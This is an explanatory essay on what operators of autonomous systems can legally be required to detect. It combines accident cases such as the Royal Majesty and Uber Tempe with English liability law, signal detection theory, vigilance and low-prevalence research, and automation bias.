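# What operators of autonomous systems can realistically be required to detect

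## Operators, detection duties and legal standards of fault

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task, such as driving a car or trading shares, without a person directing each step. The law usually makes some person or organisation responsible for noticing when such a system goes wrong. This is true of traffic rules, the law of war, financial regulation, medical liability and, more recently, AI legislation. Whether people are able to notice is a question for human-factors research, the study of how people perform when they work with machines.

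A shipping accident shows the difficulty. On 10 June 1995 the passenger ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground on a shoal off Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers on watch thought they were. According to *Safety Recommendation M-97-21 through -26* (1997), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the cruise industry, the cable to the GPS antenna had separated 52 minutes after departure. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, an estimate of position from speed and heading, and the autopilot stopped correcting for wind and current. The receiver sounded an alarm for one second, in a chart room behind the bridge. The display on the officers' main console did not perceptibly change, and for more than a day no officer noticed that the ship had lost its GPS signal.

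Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The officers were in charge of the ship throughout, it was their job to know where it was, and towards the end they had several clues that it was off course. But the equipment gave them almost no sign that it had failed. How much can the law realistically require the operator of an autonomous system to detect, and who should be responsible for the failures that the operator can't be required to detect?

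### What counts as a detection duty

An operator is the person or organisation that runs an autonomous system once it is in use. A detection duty is a legal requirement to notice, in time to act, that the system is failing or that its output is wrong. An operator who discovers a failure only after it has caused harm has not met the duty.

A duty to intervene starts once somebody has noticed a warning sign. Shortly before the *Royal Majesty* grounded, the lookouts told the second officer that they could see a flashing red light and then blue and white water ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing, which is a different fault from missing a one-second alarm in another room.

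A duty to test applies earlier, before the system is used. The NTSB concluded that a failure modes and effects analysis would probably have exposed the weakness in the ship's navigation equipment. In this analysis, which is routine in aerospace, engineers list the ways a system can fail and trace the consequences of each. A duty to report applies after the harm, so a company can comply fully even if it missed every failure as it happened.

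In August 2024, a 45-foot pleasure boat ran over a small uncrewed research vessel on Lake Erie. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was running the vessel in a mode that held its position automatically while a pilot monitored it from shore. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that NOAA test whether other boaters can detect its uncrewed vessels. The NTSB separately recommended remote monitoring suited to each vessel's actual autonomy, operating mode and location, which a vessel would still need if it passed the test.

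English lawyers make a similar distinction. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, sets out how existing law treats unintended harm from AI. The Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by a senior judge, published it in July 2026. The law firm Mills & Reeve, summarising the statement, lists poor due diligence, insufficient testing and failure to maintain human oversight as separate ways a professional can be negligent.

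### The detection chain

Any duty to detect failures assumes that a failure leaves a visible sign, and that the person responsible is looking, recognises what the sign means, and has the authority and time to act on it. Each of these assumptions has failed in practice or plausibly could.

On the *Royal Majesty*, the failure was hard to detect mainly because the signs of it were so slight. Apart from the one-second alarm, the only indication at the time was a pair of very small abbreviations on the GPS receiver's screen, which the officers could not easily see from the command console.

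One night in March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the woman in the driver's seat had been glancing down towards her mobile phone and looked up about one second before impact.

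HMNZS *Manawanui*, a survey ship of the Royal New Zealand Navy, grounded and sank off Samoa in October 2024 after its crew failed to recognise that the autopilot was still engaged. The New Zealand Defence Force statement *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024) attributes the grounding to a series of human errors that left the autopilot on. The crew saw that the ship was not responding to their changes of direction, but they thought the thruster controls were faulty, as the head of the navy explained in Baird Maritime's *Court of inquiry finds "series of human errors" caused HMNZS Manawanui grounding*.

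The authority to stop a system is easy to overlook, because the person who spots a problem is often junior to the person who holds that authority. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses software to look for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist who sees that the software is wrong can override it for that patient, but the clinical lead is the one who suspends it for a whole class of cases. A radiologist who notices a pattern of errors therefore depends on someone else to end it.

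The Uber car's software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency to soften a collision, and relied on the person in the driver's seat to brake. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit. At 45 miles an hour a car covers about 20 metres in a second, so she could do very little by the time she looked up.

Gaube and colleagues reach nearly the same list in their research. They treat monitoring as a signal detection task, a standard way of describing how observers tell a failure from normal operation. In their account, monitoring succeeds if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. They put authority, skill and practical feasibility under a second heading, intervention. That division makes sense for research, but a legal duty to notice in time to act has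 to cover both monitoring and intervention, because it achieves nothing if the person who sees the failure has no means of stopping it.

The links also multiply. If *p*₁ is the chance that the failure leaves a sign, *p*₂ the chance that the person is looking given that there is a sign, and so on, then the chance that the whole chain holds is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

If, for illustration, each of the five links holds nine times in ten, the operator catches the failure in time in only about 59 cases out of 100. If four links hold 99 times in 100 and the fifth holds half the time, the figure drops to 48, and training the person on duty further will barely raise it unless training affects the weak link.

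### The individual operator, the operating organisation and the maker

Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, asks who should compensate a job applicant who suffers unfair discrimination by an AI tool while a human-resources professional is supervising its output. It could be the professional, the company that procured the software or the developer. The same three parties appear in almost every case of a missed failure. The individual operator is the person at the wheel, the screen or the bedside. The operating organisation employs or directs that person and decides to use the system. The maker designs and supplies it. (The EU AI Act has its own terms, "deployer" and "provider", which correspond only roughly to the operating side and the maker.)

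Most of the detection chain is outside the control of the person on duty. The maker largely decides whether a failure leaves a sign. The operating organisation sets shift lengths, pays for training and decides whether the person on duty may stop the machine. That person controls only whether they look for the sign and, with the right training, whether they understand it.

The NTSB divided the causes of the *Royal Majesty* grounding along these lines. It cited the watch officers' overreliance on the automation and the second officer's failure to respond to the later clues. It also cited the cruise line's failure to make sure its officers understood the system. The autopilot's manufacturer had offered classroom and simulator courses, but the ship's owner had bought none. Finally, it cited the design and installation of the equipment. The installer had not connected the GPS receiver to an available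 external alarm that was loud and continuous, and the autopilot did not compare the GPS position with the one from Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system on the ship. Comparing the two positions and sounding an alarm when they differed might have prevented the accident.

One company can fill two of the roles, as Uber did in Tempe, where it both built the driving system and employed the person who was meant to watch it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. That ordering is debatable, because if a company knows that people who watch a reliable machine tend to stop watching, an employee's distraction looks more like a foreseeable result of how the company set up the job than a separate cause.

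Dividing oversight among several people can diffuse responsibility, a risk Gaube and colleagues identified in a hiring system with two designated overseers. Legislators can address this by transferring a duty entirely to another party. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, according to a policy brief from the think tank interface, the person in the car is not criminally liable for how it drives while it is driving itself, and the developer is responsible instead.

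### Standards of fault

The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident but leaves the courts to decide who is liable. Courts may judge the same undetected failure under any of several standards of fault.

Negligence is the ordinary standard of fault. People who owe others a duty of care are negligent if they do less than a reasonably careful person would have done in the same position, and they must compensate for the resulting harm. The test is objective, so defendants who did their best are still liable if they fell short of that standard. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how well the court believes a careful person can monitor a machine. Professionals such as doctors must use reasonable skill and care. *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the law firm Pinsent Masons' commentary on the Taskforce's statement, notes that what this requires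 will change as AI does. An organisation can also be negligent in its own right, for instance by having untrained staff use a system they do not understand.

Some rules depend on what the defendant knew, and under the doctrine of constructive knowledge the law treats people as knowing what they should have known. The *Royal Majesty*'s second officer had failed to see a buoy that he expected to pass. If he had widened his radar range from 6 to 12 miles, he would have seen Nantucket Island on the screen, and a chart would have shown him that the nearest flashing red light marked the shoal. A court could readily treat an officer with those clues and instruments as knowing that the ship was off course. It would have much more trouble treating him as knowing about the antenna cable on the first afternoon. The doctrine makes most sense where a sign existed and an ordinary check would have found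 it.

Recklessness requires more than carelessness. A reckless person sees a serious risk and takes it anyway, without good reason, although in some legal systems it is enough that the risk was too obvious to miss. A safety driver who glances down at a phone once is careless, but a company whose own recordings show its drivers looking at their phones on most trips is much closer to reckless if it sends them out again the next morning. Many serious criminal offences require recklessness, as do many awards of punitive damages in the United States.

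Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes the two main American forms. Commercial sellers are strictly liable for injuries from the foreseeable use of a product with a defect in its design, manufacture or accompanying information. People who engage in unusual activities that remain highly dangerous even with reasonable care are strictly liable for the foreseeable harm. The claimant must still prove the defect or danger and that it caused the injury, but not that anyone should have noticed the failure as it happened.

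An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer has been. This liability depends on a wrong by an employee. If no reasonable person could have caught the failure, the individual operator was not negligent, so the employer is not vicariously liable. The injured person can then only claim that the organisation itself was careless, or rely on strict liability.

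Comparative fault divides a loss among those who contributed to it. English law's version, contributory negligence, reduces but never eliminates the damages of a claimant who was partly to blame, so an operator that misses a failure can recover less of its own loss. According to Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce's examples include an AI user who fails to intervene when errors first emerge. Suppose a firm loses £100,000 because a tool misprices its orders, and its staff saw the first wrong prices but carried on. A court that put the firm's share of the blame at 30 per cent would award it £70,000.

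SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees no need for a new body of law to deal with these harms. In a statement that does not bind the courts, the Taskforce considers a developer or deployer highly likely to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. It says that much will depend on "the degree of supervision that is exercised or should have been exercised". The words "should have been exercised" leave a court to decide how much supervision was possible.

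### Five kinds of detection duty

Laws now in force, or in preparation, ask for detection in five main ways, which differ chiefly in what prompts the person to check.

| Duty | Example | What prompts the check |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous watching | A driver keeps watching the road while the car steers and controls its own speed | Nothing; the watch never stops |
| Answering a call to take over | A person in a self-driving car takes the wheel when the car requests it | A request from the system |
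| Verifying before acting | A drone crew confirms that a target is military before it fires | The decision to act |
| Running alarms and limits | A trading firm sets automatic limits on its orders and keeps a control that cancels them all | An alarm, or an order that breaches a limit |
| Reviewing each recommendation | A doctor considers a program's suggested diagnosis before accepting it | Each new output |

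Verification can come very late. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report that US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an entirely false intelligence report written with the help of AI. According to CNN's sources, military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error.

Duties as different as these can be compared by asking who must notice what, how quickly, with what help, and with what consequence for a miss. On Lake Erie, someone had to notice any boat heading towards a vessel that showed only about a foot of hull above the water. That job fell to one pilot, who was working from home, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026). The pleasure boat was travelling at about 20 knots, or a nautical mile every three minutes. The pilot had little help.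 The vessel's navigation cameras were off and, as Schuler's *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (2026) explains, the vessel could not assess nearby traffic and steer clear by itself.

The consequence of a missed detection is the hardest of the five to state. The NTSB judged the monitoring insufficient for waters that pleasure boats frequent, but it addressed its six recommendations to the Coast Guard, NOAA and the manufacturer, not the pilot. There was no industry-wide standard for the navigational safety of uncrewed vessels that anyone could have broken. According to Swanson, a Coast Guard officer has argued that such vessels do not comply with the general rules on keeping a proper watch. The Coast Guard had been drafting policies on uncrewed vessels since 2020 but had not published them when the NTSB issued its findings in October 2026.

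## How often people notice rare failures

When a court asks what a careful operator should have noticed, the question is partly about human perception. Psychologists have studied this in watchkeepers for more than 75 years, mostly with people looking for rare things, such as submarines on a radar screen, weapons in luggage or tumours in X-ray images. Failures of an autonomous system are usually rare too, and rarity affects both how many failures people catch and how many of their warnings are worth acting on.

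### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose somebody checks an autonomous system's outputs, a few of which are wrong. In signal detection theory, reporting a wrong output is a hit and letting one through is a miss. Reporting a correct output is a false alarm, and letting one through is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs the person reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs the person reports. A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since anyone can reach a hit rate of 100 per cent by reporting everything.

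The theory assumes that each output gives the observer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Failures give more of it on average, but the amounts vary, so some correct outputs look worse than some failures. The observer reports an output when the evidence passes a threshold. In the simplest version, the evidence from correct outputs and the evidence from failures follow two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, or *d*′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

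*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Somebody who is guessing has a *d*′ of 0. The criterion describes where the threshold lies:

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)].

A criterion of zero is neutral, meaning that the proportion of failures the observer misses equals the proportion of correct outputs they wrongly report as failures. An observer with a higher criterion needs more evidence before reporting a failure, so they miss more failures but raise fewer false alarms. People can change their criterion immediately by deciding to be more suspicious. Raising sensitivity usually takes better displays, better training or an easier task.

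### One failure in a thousand

An observer with a *d*′ of 2 and a neutral criterion catches 84 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 16 per cent of correct outputs. If the system fails in 10 of 10,000 cases, a base rate of one in a thousand, the observer catches about 8 of the 10 failures and wrongly flags about 1,600 of the 9,990 correct outputs. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, is roughly half of one per cent. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the organisation needs about 265 hours to check them all.

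Few organisations would tolerate that for long. Suppose the managers insist that half of all alarms must be real. The observer still can't tell failures from normal operation any better, so can comply only by raising the threshold until hits and false alarms are equal in number. Correct outputs outnumber failures by 999 to 1, so the hit rate must be 999 times the false-alarm rate. With a *d*′ of 2, that happens only when the hit rate falls to about 1.5 per cent. In a million cases with 1,000 failures, the observer would catch about 15, raise about 15 false alarms and miss the other 985.

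Where should the threshold be? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes ways of testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard answer. The observer should report an output once the evidence is β* times as likely to come from a failure as from a correct output, where

β* = (share of correct cases ÷ share of failures) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss).

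In the example the first term is 999, so a neutral criterion is right only if a miss matters about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, counting the benefit lost by not deciding correctly in each case. The table shows how the same observer performs if misses matter less than that.

| How much more a miss matters than a false alarm | Failures caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 9,990 correct cases | Share of alarms that are real |
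|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 times (neutral criterion) | 8.4 | 1,585 | 0.5% |
| 100 times | 4.4 | 157 | 2.7% |
| 1.7 times | 0.15 | 0.15 | 50% |

The last row depends on the extreme tails of the bell curves, which are hard to measure in real people, so the 1.5 per cent is only an illustration. A driver watching the road also doesn't face separate, countable cases. Regardless of these details, when failures are rare enough, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than hits.

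A rule that tells operators to "detect anomalies" does not specify a row of the table. An operator in the top row can claim to be vigilant, and one in the bottom row can claim that its alarms are credible. After an accident, a court can easily conclude that a careful person would have caught the failure, because it doesn't see the hundreds of false alarms that the operator would have had to accept in order to catch it. A rule-maker who wants most failures caught must either accept those false alarms or require something that raises sensitivity. Catching 84 per cent of failures with half of all alarms real would require a *d*′ of about 4.1, roughly double.

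### The vigilance decrement

The observer in the example never gets tired or bored. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated in 1943 why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a clock whose hand moved in regular steps, then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch it for two hours and report the occasional double step. Their detection dropped after half an hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement, and Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

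*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews research since Mackworth's first paper on the subject in 1948. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on observers' performance could reduce or remove the decrement, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. This is evidence against relying on rules that mainly tell operators to stay alert.

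Psychologists still disagree about why people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers raise their criterion, so they need more evidence before reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from noise, falls. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a drop in measured sensitivity in most of them, with an average effect size of 0.71. Thomson and colleagues later objected that much of this drop could be a measurement artifact. Observers in these experiments raise so few false alarms from the start that the number can hardly fall. If they then raise their criterion, only their hits fall, and their calculated sensitivity drops even if their actual sensitivity hasn't changed.

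To test this, Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. Some people also saw lures, the names of animals without four legs, which caused more false alarms. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and lures, the criterion still rose but sensitivity no longer fell. Klein and Feltmate accept that measured losses of sensitivity can be artefacts but think rejecting them all goes too far. They also describe a third possibility, that people's attention lapses and they respond to nothing for a while. One reanalysis of a large study found evidence of lapses where the original analysis had found evidence of falling sensitivity.

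A camera may show an employer that a watcher has looked away, but it won't show that a watcher who is looking at the screen has gradually come to want more evidence before speaking up.

It is also unclear how much detection declines with time on task outside the laboratory. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found only four earlier studies of people doing their real jobs. A wartime report on radar operators found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later study of 16 radar operators found none. In an airport study, screeners who worked for up to an hour and could choose when to stop spotted as many simulated threats as colleagues on the usual 20-minute shifts. Cancer detection by Norwegian radiologists fell by about 5 per cent over the first 100 cases of a session, while their false alarms fell by 19 per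 cent.

The team then analysed the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in the English screening programme, read by 360 experts. The experts' detection of cancer did not fall over 200 consecutive cases, which take most of them more than two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66 per cent at the start to 3.24 per cent at the 200th case, and their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The data are observational, but they come from a trial in which two experts read each batch, sometimes in opposite orders. When the orders were opposite, the recall rate still fell for both experts, so the fall was not simply due to harder cases coming first.

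Experts reading mammograms can look at each image for as long as they need and decide when to rest. Mackworth's observers couldn't control the pace, and the double step of the clock hand they were watching for was over in a moment. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why they found no decline in detection over time, while Mackworth did. If so, the laboratory findings apply more to people who must watch a machine in motion than to people who review its recommendations one at a time. A doctor reviewing a program's suggested diagnosis is closer to the mammogram reader, at least if the hospital allows enough time.

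### Why people miss rare targets

People can also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are fresh and have unlimited time. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task and varied only how often a target appeared. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained a target, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, and later experiments have also found it with road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms.

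*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) reports the most realistic test. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3 to about 1 per cent, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an added case. They missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 per cent. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so at least those seven were visible in the images.

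The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, 20 per cent against 27, although the difference could be due to chance. The formulas above give a *d*′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a higher criterion may not be the whole explanation. Radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and had no patients waiting. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, but they argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic.

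*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers used a much stricter criterion for reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80, where 0.8 is conventionally large), but their sensitivity showed no consistent change. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The true shift in criterion may be smaller than 1.80, because smaller studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign that researchers left weaker results unpublished.

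Few of these studies tested targets rarer than one in a hundred, though many failures that matter to the law are rarer than that. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. These frequencies are for individual items, and targets as a whole were more common. An overseer of an autonomous system may be in a similar position, because failures in general can be fairly familiar even when the one that does the damage is new.

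Not every study finds the effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that observers often recognize a rare target but have already pressed the wrong button out of habit, and that they correct the mistake when allowed to. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reply that this holds for simple searches, but that a chance to correct did not help in harder ones. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which even novices missed no more of the rare targets, possibly because the task was easy. That fits the theory, because when failures look very different from normal operation, an observer can raise the threshold a good deal and still catch nearly all of them.

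When failures become rarer, β* goes up, so an observer who adopts a higher criterion and wants more evidence is following the formula, not simply being careless. Evans and colleagues make a similar point: in everyday life it is usually sensible to doubt that you have seen something very unlikely. This becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm and the observer's habits don't reflect that. A negligence standard based on what a reasonable person would do has to account for the fact that reasonable people, including experts, behave this way.

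### What raises detection, and by how much

NHS guidance on cervical screening called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European aviation rules call for one every 20 to 30 minutes in baggage screening. Some laboratory evidence supports breaks. In one early experiment with a version of Mackworth's clock, a 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. In the English mammography data, however, experts were more willing to recall women after a break but no better at finding cancers, and this increase in willingness was greater after a night's rest than after a 20-minute break. Breaks probably help most where signals are brief and the machine sets the pace.

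Feedback can make observers more likely to miss rare targets. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, feedback on accuracy after every case was associated with a larger rise in the criterion, the amount of evidence observers need before they report a target. When targets are rare, almost all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so observers learn to expect nothing. In one mammography task, researchers reversed the effect by exaggerating how many cancers observers had missed, which made them too ready to report cancer. An employer can hardly run an oversight system on false feedback, and it often doesn't know which outputs were wrong until much later.

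Inserted test targets avoid both difficulties, since the organisation knows the right answer and the observer sees more failures. Airports have used them for years in threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds stored pictures of weapons or bombs to images of real luggage, and the screener learns at once whether they caught the fake (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the principle with students searching for letters. In the experiment that tracked eye movements, inserted targets raised the hit rate for real ones from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent with no significant change in false alarms. The share of targets the students never looked at fell from 17.8 to 12.5 per cent.

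The tests that produced this gain took up a quarter of the trials in that block. In another of the experiments, the students looked for two different letters, but the test targets were all the same letter, and detection of the other letter did not improve. An organisation can only plant failures it has thought of, so test targets offer little protection against a new kind of failure.

Other experiments have found that inserted targets mainly lower the criterion, meaning that people report a target on less evidence. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007. Only one, short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback, raised the detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. Chen and Howe hoped that one reader with many inserted targets could outperform the two readers that Victoria,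 Australia, assigns to each mammogram. With more realistic images, the inserted targets increased both hits and false alarms but left sensitivity about the same, so they did not recommend a clinical trial. Lowering the criterion is still worthwhile if misses matter much more than false alarms, but somebody has to deal with the extra alarms.

A second observer helps less when the two people make related mistakes, as they often do in practice. If their mistakes are unrelated, two people with a *d*′ of 2 who check every case independently catch 9.7 of the 10 failures in the earlier example when either can raise the alarm, with about 2,900 false alarms. If both must agree, they catch 7.1, with about 250 false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues found that a pair missed no fewer rare targets than the better of the two alone, because both people tended to overlook the same ones. Becker and colleagues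 cite a later study in which a second reader did reduce the effect, so the evidence is mixed.

In the English breast-screening programme, two experts read each woman's mammograms, and according to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* a third reader or a group settles disagreements. At most centres the second expert could see the first's decision, which made the two opinions less independent. In the data that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed, screening found 8,761 cancers and another 2,046 were found through symptoms within three years, although some of those may not have been visible at the time of screening.

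Several more obvious remedies have failed to remove the low-prevalence effect, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they have not yet looked at. Researchers recently did remove it by asking people to pick the item that looked most like a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But this method produces a suspect in every image, and when another team also asked whether the suspect was really a target, the effect came back.

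### People checking AI

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to two things an overseer might have to detect, inaccurate outputs and unfair ones. People may disagree about whether an output is unfair, whereas an inaccurate output is wrong by some standard, even if the overseer can't apply that standard in time.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses an example of a hiring tool. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's selection rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is unfair by the threshold the tool's provider has set. But the overseer or their manager may reasonably disagree, and it is not clear that the provider's definition binds them. The numbers are also so small that selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. Without agreement on whether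 the result is unfair, nobody can calculate a hit rate or show that the overseer missed something. Gaube and colleagues assign the monitoring of fairness between groups to a separate level of oversight that uses data from many decisions over days or weeks, which at least gives the overseer enough cases to see a pattern.

Recent experiments have begun to measure how well people catch errors when there is a right answer. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts on AI ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and rejected 10 per cent of the correct ratings, a *d*′ of about 1.1. They caught 55 per cent of ratings that were four points out, but only 29 per cent of those that were two points out. If one rating in a thousand were wrong and these rates held, the experts would catch about 4 of the 10 errors in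 10,000 ratings and wrongly reject about 1,000 correct ones. They also often seemed to recognise a bad rating without changing their own.

The same trade-off applies when an organisation hands the checking to another AI system. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that when language models act as overseers, showing them a record of how the work was done shifts their criterion. Such a shift reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a rise in sensitivity would reduce both.

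All of this makes it hard to know whether a given overseer is any good. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which are expensive. A checklist can confirm that somebody is on duty and has had training, but it doesn't measure what share of failures they notice. If one case in a thousand is a failure, an organisation would have to follow 100,000 cases to observe 100 real failures. Planting 100 known errors is quicker, but they need to arrive slowly and unannounced, because the Boston radiologists missed more than twice as many cancers in their daily work as they did when they knew they were being tested.

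## Why people over-rely on systems that usually work

The Boston radiologists were looking for cancers themselves, whereas the overseer of an autonomous system more often checks work that a machine has already done, usually correctly. Overseers therefore have another reason to miss failures, which is that they learn that checking rarely finds a problem and so check less.

### Complacency and automation bias

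Automation complacency means checking a system too little because it usually works. A ship's officer is complacent in this sense if he stops comparing the GPS position with a second navigation system because the two have agreed for months. The experiments described below measure only what people detect, so they are not evidence of bad character, even though "complacency" suggests smugness in everyday use.

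Automation bias means following a system's output, or the absence of an alert, against other available evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who wrongly accepts an AI diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Psychologists call this an error of commission, because the doctor acts on a wrong output. A nurse who sees a patient struggling to breathe but waits because the monitor's alarm has not sounded makes an error of omission.

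A court could more easily treat the doctor and the nurse as knowing that something was wrong, because they had the contrary evidence in front of them, while the officer never obtained the second reading.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of why oversight of automation goes wrong. It is mainly about process plants, where a computer controls production and people in a control room step in if something unusual happens.

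Her argument starts with designers, who may automate because they think people are unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, and they leave the rest to the operator, who has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that automation stops people from practising. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, while novices overshoot and have to correct. After years of only watching the machine, an experienced operator may have become a novice again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without frequent use. Operators who only monitor also lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what was happening, but a sudden takeover allows no time for that. A takeover also needs more skill than normal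 running, because it usually means that something has gone wrong. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Bainbridge inferred from Mackworth's vigilance research that nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to do the monitoring. But somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator who has seen it work for a long time won't be checking it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

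Bainbridge's last premise is that an organisation installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person can. The person monitoring it therefore can't check in real time that each decision is right, only whether the results look acceptable. If the organisation automated because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor basis for overruling the computer. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

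The half-hour limit is too absolute, as the English mammography data show. The last premise assumes that checking an answer is about as hard as producing it, but checking is often easier. For example, a driver can confirm in seconds that a suggested route avoids a closed road, however long the computer took to find it. Neither objection applies to the premise about skill, which implies that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

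Bainbridge suggested having operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or letting them practise on a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, since a controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is out of control. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would do. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Under this approach, operators would not be responsible for detecting every failure.

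### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems, and they were supposed to notice any malfunction the routine missed. For some people the routine's reliability stayed constant, and for others it changed every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at detecting its failures.

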